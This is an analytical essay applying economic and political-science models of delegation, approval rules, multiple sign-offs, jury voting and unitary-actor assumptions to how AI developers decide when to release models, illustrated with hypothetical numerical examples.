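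Time pressure shifts real authority from a boss to her subordinates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who has a shorter deadline or supervises too many people investigates less and is more likely to approve whatever reaches her. So if a rival is about to launch and the chief executive has one evening to read a release plan, the plan's author may effectively make the decision. If the product unit wrote the plan, the company may test for two weeks rather than four, even though the chief executive still holds all the formal authority.

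The threat of interference can also make people hide things. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's may withhold information that would help the boss investigate. A product manager who knows which customer uses are most dangerous might keep quiet for this reason, without writing anything false.

### Who pays for the tests and who sets the bar?

Testing also delays the launch, and the unit harmed by the delay may not be the one that decides when there is enough evidence. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this split mainly through drug approval, but they also mention a company division that collects evidence to persuade headquarters to launch a product. In a model release, the product unit can be the applicant that pays for the tests, and the safety unit can be the approver.

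The model is either safe or dangerous. Each test result raises or lowers the probability that it is safe, and everybody sees the results. Product wants approval whether or not the model is safe. It keeps testing until the probability reaches the level the approver requires, or stops when the probability falls so low that more tests aren't worth the money.

Suppose a dangerous release would harm the approver four times as much as a safe release would benefit it. The approver then breaks even at an 80% probability that the model is safe. If product can make only one request, which the approver must accept or reject for good, product stops testing at 80% and gets its approval. If the approver can keep asking for more evidence, it requires a probability above 80%, because it benefits from the extra tests but doesn't have to run them. But product then gives up sooner, because it needs more evidence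 to get approval.

A hypothetical set of 100 models, half of them safe, illustrates both effects. Suppose the product unit gives up at 20% when the bar is 80%, and at 35% when the bar is 95%.

| Bar for approval | Product gives up at | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Safe models abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 35% | 25 | About 1 | About 26 |

The higher bar prevents about nine dangerous releases but also blocks 16 safe ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a blocked safe one.

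Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the approver commits beforehand to a somewhat lower bar than it would otherwise insist on. Product then tests for longer before giving up, and the approver gets more of the information it wants. The commitment is hard to keep because the approver will want a few more tests once product reaches the bar. If a safety team asks for them, product may be less willing to fund tests on the next model. Published thresholds in a safety framework could serve as this commitment, though OpenAI's leadership can still change them.

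This still works if Product sees the results privately first and discloses them later, as long as it can prove them and the approver knows how long the testing lasted. A testing log would help by showing whether three clean days were the whole test or were picked from a month of testing.

Henry and Ottaviani find that when tests are expensive or delay is costly, the single-request arrangement can produce the highest combined payoff for the applicant and approver, even though it gives the applicant the most power. This result doesn't support giving the product unit more control if an AI model could harm people outside the company and the approver doesn't count that harm.

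This model fits a frontier release badly in two ways. Product is unlikely to abandon an AI system that took enormous resources to train. If the bar is high, it might instead ask the chief executive to lower it, or propose a limited release that needs less evidence. The model also assumes that nothing ships without approval. If the default is to ship in week 0, product has no reason to run tests, because it can get its release without them.

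### Do people inside AI developers hold things back?

The advice models assume that the chief executive knows each adviser's bias. In practice, the head of safety may be new or may hold different opinions from the staff. If safety wants exactly what the chief executive wants, but the chief executive believes it always demands three extra weeks, an honest warning will have no effect. An adviser could correct this belief over several releases by reporting good news as readily as bad, but the simple model covers only one decision.

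They also reduce risk to a single number. A real model may be worrying at hacking and harmless in biology, and the safety unit may be biased about the launch date without being biased about everything. If two filters cost the same and delay the launch equally, the safety unit has no reason to mislead anyone about which one works better, so the chief executive could trust its advice on that choice while discounting its advice on timing. All of this concerns people who deliberately slant what they report, not reviewers who make honest mistakes.

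There is little direct evidence that staff at AI developers withhold or soften information. The best-known accusation is against a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples in the announcement, and the members who made the accusation were one side of a bitter dispute. According to OpenAI's own summary, a law firm later concluded that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety. The accusation suggests that directors can feel badly informed by a chief executive, but it is poor evidence that safety staff withhold test results from chief executives.

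Qi reports second-hand that companies overruled employees who asked for delays. This is nearly the opposite problem, since those employees did speak up. It is relevant here only if their colleagues concluded that speaking up, or investigating at all, was a waste of time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a culture that would make softened reports more likely, but the allegation is unproven.

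Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what testers at a frontier developer found with what their chief executive read. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a report has been softened, because a softened report about a dangerous model may look just like an accurate report about a safer one. Earlier drafts or the testers' own notes could reveal the difference. Outsiders might obtain them through a lawsuit or an official inquiry, though staff who expect that could start softening the drafts too.

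## Do more sign-offs prevent bad releases?

Units that want the same thing and hide nothing from each other can still disagree about a release, because test results are hard to interpret and people misjudge them. A second signature gives the company another chance to catch a dangerous model, but also another chance to hold back a safe one. Whether it helps depends on how the company combines the signatures and on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

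### Both signatures or either one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986) compares two ways of screening projects. In a hierarchy, a lower office sends the projects it likes to a higher office, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance at the other. Sah and Stiglitz mainly had bureaucracies and markets in mind, but they note that the analysis also applies inside large companies. A developer works like a hierarchy if a release needs signatures from both the safety team and the security team, and like a polyarchy if a product team that one reviewer turns down can ask another.

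To see the difference, imagine two reviewers who each pass a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake about a model doesn't make the other's more likely. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Rule | Chance of releasing a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.9 | 0.3 |
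| Both must approve | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Either can approve | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 |

Now let 90% of models be safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one costs L, and an unreleased model is worth nothing. The average value per model is

both must approve: 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.09 × L = 0.729 − 0.009L

either can approve: 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.51 × L = 0.891 − 0.051L

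Requiring one signature and requiring both are equally good when 0.162 = 0.042L, where L is the loss from an unsafe release. This gives an L of about 3.9. The company should require both signatures if the loss is larger than that, but one should be enough if it is smaller.

Sah and Stiglitz also derive this result more intuitively. The two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree. Out of 1,000 models, they disagree about 162 safe ones and 42 unsafe ones. Releasing all of these gains 162 and loses 42L, so it is worthwhile only if L is below 3.9. A single reviewer's results are always halfway between those of the two rules, so one reviewer is never the best choice unless the second review costs too much.

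For a model that could cause a catastrophe, L should be far above 3.9, which seems to favor requiring more signatures. Requiring three signatures instead of two is worthwhile once L exceeds 11.6, and requiring a fourth is worthwhile once it exceeds 34.7. But the company can also add reviewers without requiring all of them to approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, study how much agreement committees should require, given the cost of each evaluation. In the example, a rule that two of three reviewers must approve releases 97% of safe models and 22% of unsafe ones. At L = 10, this rule is worth 0.66 per model, compared with 0.64 for two required signatures and 0.63 for three.

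The default also matters. A company that ships a model unless somebody objects in effect requires everyone's approval, and one that ships unless everybody objects lets any single reviewer approve it. Sah and Stiglitz show that the two rules in each pair are equivalent if coordination takes no effort. In practice messages get lost, which delays the release if the company needs signatures but may let an unsafe model out if it needs objections.

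### Reviewers who read the same report

The share of unsafe models released falls from 30% to 9% only if the two reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers always agree, they release 30% of unsafe models whether the company requires one signature or two.

Reviewers at a developer may well read the same evaluation, and the evaluation itself can be misleading. Say that for one unsafe model in five the tests miss the danger completely, so that each reviewer passes it with probability 0.9, as if it were safe. When the tests do reveal the danger, each passes it with probability 0.15. One reviewer still releases 30% of unsafe models, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. Two required signatures now release 18%, twice as many as before:

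0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.18

Additional sign-offs soon become almost useless for telling safe releases from unsafe ones. A fourth sign-off reduces unsafe releases by about 11%, but it also reduces safe releases by 10%.

A much weaker reviewer with separate data would do better. If this reviewer ran different tests and passed half of all unsafe models, a company requiring both sign-offs would release 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of unsafe models, with no extra loss of safe ones. A company choosing between a second expert to read the safety report and a less skilled outsider to run new tests might therefore prefer the outsider.

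The same problem arises in the theory of juries. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Dietrich and List (2004) object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and many expert panels base their votes on one shared body of evidence rather than observing the truth separately. The survey chapter *Jury theorems* rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, calling it wrong in almost all real applications.

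### Signing against one's own evidence

Separate evidence helps only if reviewers act on it. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that a unanimity rule can give people a reason to ignore their own evidence. The paper studies juries that can convict only if every juror agrees, a rule meant to protect innocent defendants. The corresponding rule for a developer requires every reviewer to sign off and is meant to keep an unsafe model from being released.

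Go back to independent errors, with three required signatures and L = 10. A reviewer has seen an alarming result. If either colleague refuses, the model stays unreleased whatever she does, so her signature matters only if both of them sign. If they sign only after reassuring results, the three reviewers have two good results and one bad one between them. The odds that the model is safe started at 9 to 1. Her alarm divides them by 7, because an unsafe model is seven times as likely to produce one, and each reassuring result multiplies them by 3. The odds are now

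9 × 3 × 3 / 7 ≈ 11.6 to 1

An unsafe release does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, so releasing the model is justified if the odds that it is safe are above 10 to 1. The reviewer should therefore sign, even though her own evidence is alarming and she wants the same outcome as her colleagues.

But her colleagues can reason the same way, and then she learns less from their signatures. In the equilibrium where all reviewers follow the same rule, each signs after a reassuring result and sometimes after an alarming one. A reviewer who sees an alarming result still signs about 3% of the time when there are three reviewers, and 72% of the time when there are twelve.

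| Required signatures | Unsafe models released if reviewers follow their own evidence | Unsafe models released in equilibrium | Safe models released if reviewers follow their own evidence | Safe models released in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 73% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 6.1% | 53% | 72% |
| 12 | Less than 0.001% | 7.6% | 28% | 71% |

When the number of required signatures rises from three to twelve, the share of unsafe models released more than doubles, and slightly fewer safe ones are released. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that when a verdict must be unanimous, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. The cause is the unanimity requirement rather than the jury's size, since errors disappear as the jury grows under the less demanding rules in their model.

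*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many people behave as if they reason this way. In groups of three or six that needed unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information indicated innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well, but group decisions less well.

### What if the reviewers talk first?

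Real reviewers can tell each other what they found. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) made this reply and added a straw poll before the vote. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) explains that the poll solves the problem under every voting rule if all the members would want the same verdict once they had the same information. In the example, the reviewer reports her alarm, her colleagues report their good results, and all three can see that the odds are 11.6 to 1. They then release the model because they have weighed the alarm rather than guessed what the others know.

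Coughlan also allowed for mistrials, in which a hung jury leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal. A refused release can similarly lead to more testing. When the odds are 11.6 to 1, signing is worth about 0.12 to the company, and refusing is worth nothing if it means the model is never released. But if a refusal leads to one more test that settles the question, the company's expected gain is about 0.92 minus the loss from the delay. The reviewer should then refuse unless the delay would lose most of the value of a safe release. The bad effects of unanimity should therefore be weakest where a refusal leads to more testing.

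Talking works less well if reviewers disagree about how much evidence a release needs. Austen-Smith and Feddersen give an example with three jurors. Two will convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while the third needs just one. If the third juror's own evidence suggests innocence, reporting it honestly can change the verdict only when the other two have both seen evidence of guilt. The third juror wants a conviction in that case, and so has a reason to lie. Under majority rule, jurors may be honest if they don't know each other's standards, because a lie might help produce a conviction the liar doesn't want. Under unanimity, the liar can always prevent that by voting to acquit. An impatient reviewer could likewise play down an alarm in the meeting and still refuse to sign if the others reported serious problems. This works only if nobody can check the reports, so requiring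 reviewers to circulate their test logs would make it much harder.

Discussion looks more helpful in laboratory experiments than in this theory. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, varied the voting rule and whether participants' interests conflicted. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient under all the rules. *Deliberative Voting* shows a related result in theory: with discussion, many rules short of unanimity can produce the same outcomes. An analyst who knows that reviewers discuss their evidence freely should therefore worry less about whether the company requires two signatures out of three or three out of four.

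Unanimity can also improve the discussion. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that keeps gathering information until enough members agree. In their model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and they are less vulnerable than majority rule to impatient members. This is a good argument for unanimity only if reviewers can order more tests rather than having to sign by a fixed date.

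A company can also keep a veto without requiring everyone's approval. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, find that majority rule combined with a veto is better for everyone than the unanimity rules in common use. Under ordinary unanimity, a release reviewer with a mildly worrying result has to either sign or block the launch. If the company used majority rule with a veto, the reviewer could vote no without stopping the launch, and save the veto for strong evidence.

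### When somebody else will check

So far, the reviewers' accuracy has stayed the same under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz also consider reviewers who choose how strict to be. Each reviewer estimates a project's value with some error and approves it if the estimate exceeds a pass mark. The best pass mark is lower when both reviewers must approve, because the first knows that another will check the project and the second knows that another already has. Error rates measured under one rule may therefore not hold under another.

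The adjustment can change which rule is better. Sah and Stiglitz analyze a case where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. When reviewers choose their pass marks, requiring both approvals earns more if most projects are good. In the release example, with fixed error rates, 90% of models safe and L = 1, requiring only one approval is better.

Reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Take L = 10 and two required signatures, and assume that a reviewer who doesn't read the file signs everything. A careful review raises the average value of the decision by 0.61 if the other reviewer isn't reading, but by only 0.13 if the other is already reading carefully. If a careful review takes time and attention worth 0.2, one reviewer will read and the other may just sign. The company then releases 30% of unsafe models, instead of the 9% it would release if both read carefully.

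This is a reasonable use of time if a review really takes 0.2 in effort, because a second reading is worth less than that. It becomes a serious problem when reviewers do all the work but feel only part of the benefit. If each reviewer cares a quarter as much about the result as the company does, even the first careful reading is worth only about 0.15 to the person who does it, which is less than the effort it takes. Neither reviewer then reads the file, although one careful review would be worth three times that effort to the company.

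Something like this might have happened with Meta's chatbot rules, if each group that approved them assumed that another had checked the passages about children. But every group could also have read those passages and misjudged them, and we can't tell which happened from the list of approvals.

### Telling the cases apart

An analyst choosing which of these models fits a real review needs to know whether the second reviewer ran separate tests or read the first one's report. It also helps to know whether the two share a boss or helped build the AI model, since people with the same training and incentives can misread even separate data in the same way. Order matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may defer to it. If a team can take a rejected model to another reviewer, that reviewer should know about the rejection. Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewers can't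 tell new projects from previously rejected ones unless the projects are labeled.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework discloses much about the order of sign-offs. The Safety Advisory Group works from the staff's own Capabilities Report, so its review looks closer to the case of shared evidence than to independent review, unless the group uses its power to ask for deeper tests. Its advice isn't binding, so the review acts as a second filter only to the extent that leadership follows advice not to release.

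OpenAI's four outside evaluators have no vote, but they have separate staff and could supply separate data if they design their own tests. External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports would also work for a different employer, but they would start from the company's own document, so they may still make some of the same errors as its staff.

Published rules can't show how carefully people read, but refusal rates would give some indication. In the example, a second reviewer whose errors are independent turns down about 12% of the models the first has passed, so a second reviewer who has never refused anything probably isn't adding much. But if both rely on the same sometimes misleading tests, the second still turns down about 11%, which would be very hard to tell from 12% with the few models a developer releases each year. A developer could learn more by having both reviewers assess models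 it already knows are dangerous, without telling them which ones those are. Both would pass about 9 in 100 of these if their errors were independent, and about 18 in 100 if they relied on the same tests.

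## When does a divided company behave like a single decision-maker?

An analyst who only wants to predict a divided company's releases can treat it as a single decision-maker if the releases follow a pattern that one person with steady aims could have produced. The analyst can then assign the company one set of preferences and ignore the internal arguments behind its decisions. Only some divided companies can be described this way.

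### Bargains that look like one person's choice

Suppose the four units in the base example bargain over the release date and make any change that all of them prefer. They would never settle on week 11, because all four prefer week 10. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain from a change unless somebody else loses. In the example, every date from week 2 to week 10 is efficient, because any move within that range takes the release further from the ideal point of either the product unit or the safety unit.

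According to a standard result in economics, an efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities if the set of achievable utilities is convex. To see why, consider only product and safety. Plot every possible plan as a point on a chart, with product's utility on one axis and safety's on the other. The set is convex if a straight line between any two achievable points stays inside it, so its outer edge bulges outwards. You can then lay a ruler against any point on that edge without cutting into the set. The ruler's slope gives the weights, and the point it touches has the highest weighted sum because no achievable point lies beyond the ruler.

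The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in a 1988 paper that an analyst can represent a state with bureaucratic politics as a single rational actor. The same reasoning applies to a company if each unit's influence stays the same from one decision to the next.

For a numerical case, let each unit's loss be the square of the distance between the release date x and its ideal point. The company then minimises

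w₁(x − 4)² + w₂(x − 2)² + w₃(x − 6)² + w₄(x − 10)²

where the weights belong to the chief executive, product, legal and safety, and add up to 1. The sum is smallest when x is the weighted average of the ideal points. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, this is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.2 weeks

This company ranks all possible release dates exactly as one person with an ideal point of 4.2 would. It also responds to public news like one person. If everybody learns that an accident is twice as likely, each unit's ideal point moves by 3.5 weeks, and so does the release date.

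Now suppose a reorganisation changes the weights to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The release moves to

0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.6 weeks

An outsider who inferred the company's harm weight from these dates would see it rise from 11.6 to 18.7 and conclude that the company's preferences had changed, although nobody in the company has changed their mind. The company's response to private news would also surprise the outsider. If only the safety staff learn that an accident is twice as likely, the release date moves by about 0.35 weeks under the old weights and 1.4 weeks under the new ones.

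The exact release dates depend on how the units' losses grow. If each unit's loss is proportional to the distance from its ideal date, the company picks a weighted median instead of an average. This is the ideal date at which the units' weights, added in order of ideal date, reach one half of the total. Under the base formula, if delay causes every unit the same loss, the company acts on the weighted average of the units' harm weights.

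| How each unit measures its loss | Release with the first weights | Release with the second weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Plain distance | 4 | 6 |
| Base formula | 4.8 | 7.4 |

In all three versions, the shift in influence delays the release by two weeks or a little more.

### Two ways the weights can fail

Efficient bargaining doesn't guarantee that the company puts stable weights on its units' preferences. When product proposes and safety must agree, changing the default from week 12 to week 0 moves the release from week 8 to week 2, and both outcomes are efficient. If only product and safety count and their losses are squared, week 8 implies a weight of 0.75 on safety, while week 2 implies a weight of zero. An analyst who had estimated the company's preferences under the week-12 default would predict a release six weeks too late after the default changed.

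Convexity can also fail, especially when a plan comes in only a few versions. Suppose product values a full release at 10 and holding back at 0, while safety values a full release at 0 and holding back at 10. The only compromise is a limited release, which each values at 3. It is efficient, because switching to either alternative would make one unit worse off. But no weights would select it. If the weights sum to 1, the limited release always has a weighted sum of 3, while either full release or holding back has a weighted sum of at least 5.

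If the two units could take turns getting their way on successive models, each would average 5, and both would prefer this to the limited release. Taking turns makes the set of achievable utilities convex again. This may work for frequent small updates, where a unit that gives way in March can expect the other to give way in April. It seems much less realistic for a flagship model released once a year, because the head of safety may leave before the safety unit's turn comes.

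### Majority rule and the person in the middle

A company can also behave like a single decision-maker when it decides by majority vote. According to the median-voter theorem, if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is in either direction from their ideal point, the middle voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other option.

The example company has an even number of players, so we assume the chief executive breaks ties. Week 4 then beats every other date. Against any later date, product and the chief executive both vote for week 4, which gives it at least half the votes, and the chief executive breaks any tie in its favor. Against any earlier date, legal and safety join the chief executive in voting for week 4. If players rank dates by plain distance from their preferred date, the company ranks every pair of dates just as the chief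 executive does, so it is a perfect unitary actor.

Making an extreme view more extreme doesn't change the result of the vote. If safety's ideal point moved from week 10 to week 20, the vote would still produce week 4, whereas the squared-loss bargain with the first set of weights would move by one week. But the result does depend on who gets a vote. If the security team joins with an ideal point of week 10 and everybody has one vote, legal becomes the middle voter and the release moves to week 6.

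### Working out the preferences from the approval rule

In both the bargaining and voting results, the company's preferences fall within the range of its members' preferences. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, find that this is often untrue of companies that approve or reject projects by a fixed rule. They still think an analyst can treat such a company as one actor, but only with a utility function derived from the members' utilities and the rule.

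In their method, each member approves a project if its utility to that member, u, plus a random error of judgement, is above zero. Under their error distribution, this happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)). They combine the members' probabilities according to the company's decision rule, then find the utility at which a single person would approve equally often.

In a hypothetical company, two reviewers each value a release at 1 and approve it 73% of the time. If both must approve and their errors are independent, the release goes ahead 53% of the time. A single person who approved it that often would value it at only 0.14. If one approval is enough, the release goes ahead 93% of the time, which corresponds to a single person valuing it at 2.55. The average of the reviewers' values is 1 in both cases.

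If a company needs approval from both of its two members, its utility is close to the lowest of three numbers: the first member's utility, the second member's, and their sum. The sum matters when both members dislike a project, because two mistaken approvals are much less likely than one. If either member can approve a project alone, the company's utility is close to the highest of the three.

Csaszar and Eklund illustrate the consequences with a bet that pays either 10 or −10. One member values a payoff of x at 5 + x, and the other values it at −5 + 3x. By these valuations, the first would take the bet if the chance of winning were at least 25%, and the second would need at least 58%. Under the corresponding company functions, a company that requires both approvals would need 73%, and one that requires only one would need 11%. Any weighted average of the two members' functions would give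 a threshold between 25% and 58%, so it could not produce either company's figure.

This calculation applies the company's function to each possible payoff, but the result can be quite different if the members vote on the bet itself. At a 60% chance of winning, the bet is worth 7 to the first member and 1 to the second, so they would both approve it about 73% of the time. Yet the company's function gives the bet a value of −7, which implies that the company would almost certainly refuse it. A utility function that accurately describes a company's decisions about sure outcomes can therefore mislead an analyst about its gambles, such as releasing a model with uncertain risks.

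The method is more convincing when members have opposed aims. Csaszar and Eklund consider an academic department in which one faction prefers theorists and the other prefers empiricists. If hiring needs both factions' consent, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and the factions approve even the most appealing candidate only about 20% of the time. Similarly, if a developer's product team wants wide access and its safety team wants narrow access, the developer might approve only intermediate plans, and only rarely. It would look like a hesitant company with moderate tastes, although neither team is moderate.

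Their functions can also replace the usual profit-maximising firm in models of competition. In their example of two firms choosing how much to produce, output is highest when both firms require approval from only one member, who can be either of the two. If something similar holds for AI races, a race model could have to include each rival's approval rules even if it treats every rival as one actor.

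### A boss who can overrule at a cost

The companies described so far at least rank their options consistently. Their choices are therefore transitive, meaning that a company that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Bendor and Hammond count transitive preferences among the few things that follow directly from assuming a single rational actor. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, shows how easily an ordinary hierarchy can lose transitivity.

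In Jo's model of government agencies, a subordinate drafts a policy and the boss either accepts it or changes it, which takes a fixed amount of time and effort. Here the chief executive is the boss, with an ideal point of 4 weeks, and safety writes the release plan. The example again measures loss by plain distance from the ideal date, and overruling a draft is as bad for the chief executive as missing that date by three weeks.

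The chief executive prefers to release in week 4, but considers overruling a draft as bad as missing that date by three weeks. The chief executive will therefore accept any draft from week 1 to week 7, assuming that an indifferent chief executive leaves the draft alone. Safety prefers week 10, but if it proposed that, the chief executive would overrule it and move the release to week 4. So safety proposes week 7, and the chief executive accepts. If product writes the plan instead, it proposes week 2, its preferred date, and the chief executive accepts that too. The release is five weeks later when safety drafts the plan than when product does, even though the chief executive can overrule either of them.

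Now suppose the company can launch on only two dates, perhaps because it needs enough free computing capacity, and the safety unit is drafting again.

| Dates available | Safety drafts | What the chief executive would gain by overruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 2 weeks, less than the cost of 3 | 8 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 2 weeks, less than the cost of 3 | 6 |
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 4 weeks, more than the cost of 3 | 4 |

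The company chooses week 8 over week 6, week 6 over week 4, and week 4 over week 8. No utility function can describe these choices, because each chosen week would need a higher utility than the week it was chosen over, and week 8 would then need a higher utility than itself. Both people in the example have consistent preferences, and neither makes a mistake.

The inconsistency also affects choices from longer lists. If weeks 4, 6 and 8 are all possible, safety drafts week 6, because the chief executive would replace week 8 with week 4. Adding week 4 to a choice between weeks 6 and 8 therefore brings the release forward by two weeks, even though the company doesn't release in week 4. An analyst who had seen the company choose week 8 over week 6 would have no reason to expect this.

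Jo uses the model to criticise studies that treat an agency's ideal point as a weighted average of its leader's and its staff's. The release in week 7 coincides with the average of the chief executive's ideal point, week 4, and safety's, week 10, but it does not always move with that average. If safety's ideal point moves to week 12, the average rises to week 8 and the release stays at week 7. If the chief executive's ideal point moves one week later, the average rises by half a week and the release moves by a full week. An analyst who relied on the average might therefore wrongly conclude that the two have equal influence.

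A board that equates the company with its chief executive could make a serious mistake when appointing one. Suppose the board wants a release in week 4 and the safety unit drafts the plan. If the board appoints a chief executive who also wants week 4, the release will come in week 7. The board should appoint someone who wants week 1, because that person will accept nothing later than week 4. Jo calls this an overshooting effect. If the product unit drafts the plan, the same board should appoint someone who wants week 7.

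These results depend on how overruling works. In one of Jo's extensions, the boss notices the draft only some of the time, and an unnoticed draft takes effect as written. With the example's numbers, if the chief executive notices fewer than half the drafts, safety has a reason to stop compromising. It writes week 10 every time, and the release happens in week 4 when the chief executive notices and in week 10 otherwise. To an outsider, the company's preferred release date would seem to shift by six weeks at random.

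In another extension, the cost of overruling grows with the size of the change. Suppose the chief executive's loss is the squared distance from week 4, and changing a draft costs the square of the change. The chief executive then always moves the draft halfway towards week 4. Safety can ask for week 16 and get week 10, or, if week 12 is the latest possible date, ask for week 12 and get week 8. Jo finds that when nothing limits what the drafter can ask for, the outcome is always the drafter's ideal point. The company then behaves like a single decision-maker with the drafter's preferences rather than the chief executive's. A real chief executive could presumably send back an obviously inflated draft and tell safety to start again, which the model doesn't allow.

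*The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* (Jo and Rothenberg 2014) later developed the argument and again found that the same people can produce different policies under different structures. How much this matters at an AI developer depends mostly on how much delay the chief executive would accept to avoid overruling the safety unit, which outsiders can't observe directly. If that were half a week instead of three, the safety unit could push the release only to week 4.5, and an analyst who treated the chief executive as the whole company would get the date wrong by just a few days.

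### Votes that go in circles

Majority rule can also produce inconsistent choices if the options don't fit on a line. Suppose product, legal and safety vote on a full release, a limited release to paying partners, and holding the model back. Product wants the widest release possible. Legal prefers the limited release and fears the lawsuits that could follow a full one. Safety prefers to hold the model back, but if the model is released, safety wants independent researchers to be able to examine it, so it ranks the limited release last.

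| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Full release | Limited release | Hold back |
| Legal | Limited release | Hold back | Full release |
| Safety | Hold back | Full release | Limited release |

Product and safety prefer full release to limited release, so full release wins that vote two to one. Limited release beats holding back by the same margin, because product and legal prefer it. But legal and safety prefer holding back to full release, so whichever option the company picks, two of the three voters would prefer another.

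If the company votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. A chair who wants a full release can get it by starting with a vote between the limited release and holding back. The limited release wins that vote and then loses to the full release. A chair with a different preference could get a different result from the same three voters by changing the order of the votes.

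The median-voter theorem doesn't apply because the safety unit likes the intermediate option least. If it ranked the limited release second, the limited release would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear. Cycles are therefore less likely when people disagree only about a date than when a plan combines a date, a set of filters and a list of customers, since such plans generally have no natural middle.

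Companies seldom vote on releases, so there is good reason to expect few literal voting cycles, although boards do vote. At OpenAI, for instance, the chief executive or a designee decides, and one person's ranking can't produce a voting cycle. But the single-actor model can still fail, because the company in Jo's example makes circular choices without ever voting.

Cycles also lead to a more general objection to company-wide preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Csaszar and Eklund reply that Arrow was looking for an ideal rule, while they only want to describe what happens under an actual one. Their reply is fair for a company that accepts or rejects one project at a time, but it doesn't help with a three-way choice like the one above, where the actual rule produces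 no consistent ranking to describe.

### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

A group can contradict itself even if all its members want the same thing. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem for groups that must judge several connected claims. Suppose a developer's rule is to release a model if and only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards are sufficient. Three reviewers accept the rule and vote honestly.

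| Reviewer | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Should the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No | No |
| Security | No | Yes | No |
| Legal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent. But a majority finds that the tests were adequate, a majority finds that the safeguards are sufficient, and a majority votes against the release, even though the company's rule requires it given those two findings. Someone reading the minutes as if one person had written them might suspect a hidden motive.

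List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members an equal say and treats every claim in the same way. A company has to give up one of these features. It could vote only on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, which would lead it to release the model, or vote only on the release, which would lead it to withhold the model.

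Safety frameworks that require separate findings on capabilities and safeguards encourage a company to vote on the conditions. This makes the written record coherent, but it also gives reviewers a reason to misreport. The safety reviewer thinks the release would be a mistake and can prevent it by also claiming that the tests were inadequate. The majority then rejects the tests, and the model is not released. An analyst could read the record as the careful judgement of a single decision-maker. A chief executive who hears all three reviewers and decides alone avoids the contradiction, though the reviewers may still slant their reports.

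### When the shortcut is safe

Some theorists defend single-actor models without claiming that organisations are consistent. According to Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?*, the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay treated the state as one actor because he expected this to yield more predictions, though he didn't think it was realistic. He thought the alternative was too chaotic for theory. The essay replies that people who compete for control still follow rules and respond to incentives, so a theorist can model them too. Jo's example supports this reply, since two ideal points and one cost are enough to predict a release in week 7. But an analyst has to know all three numbers and who writes the draft.

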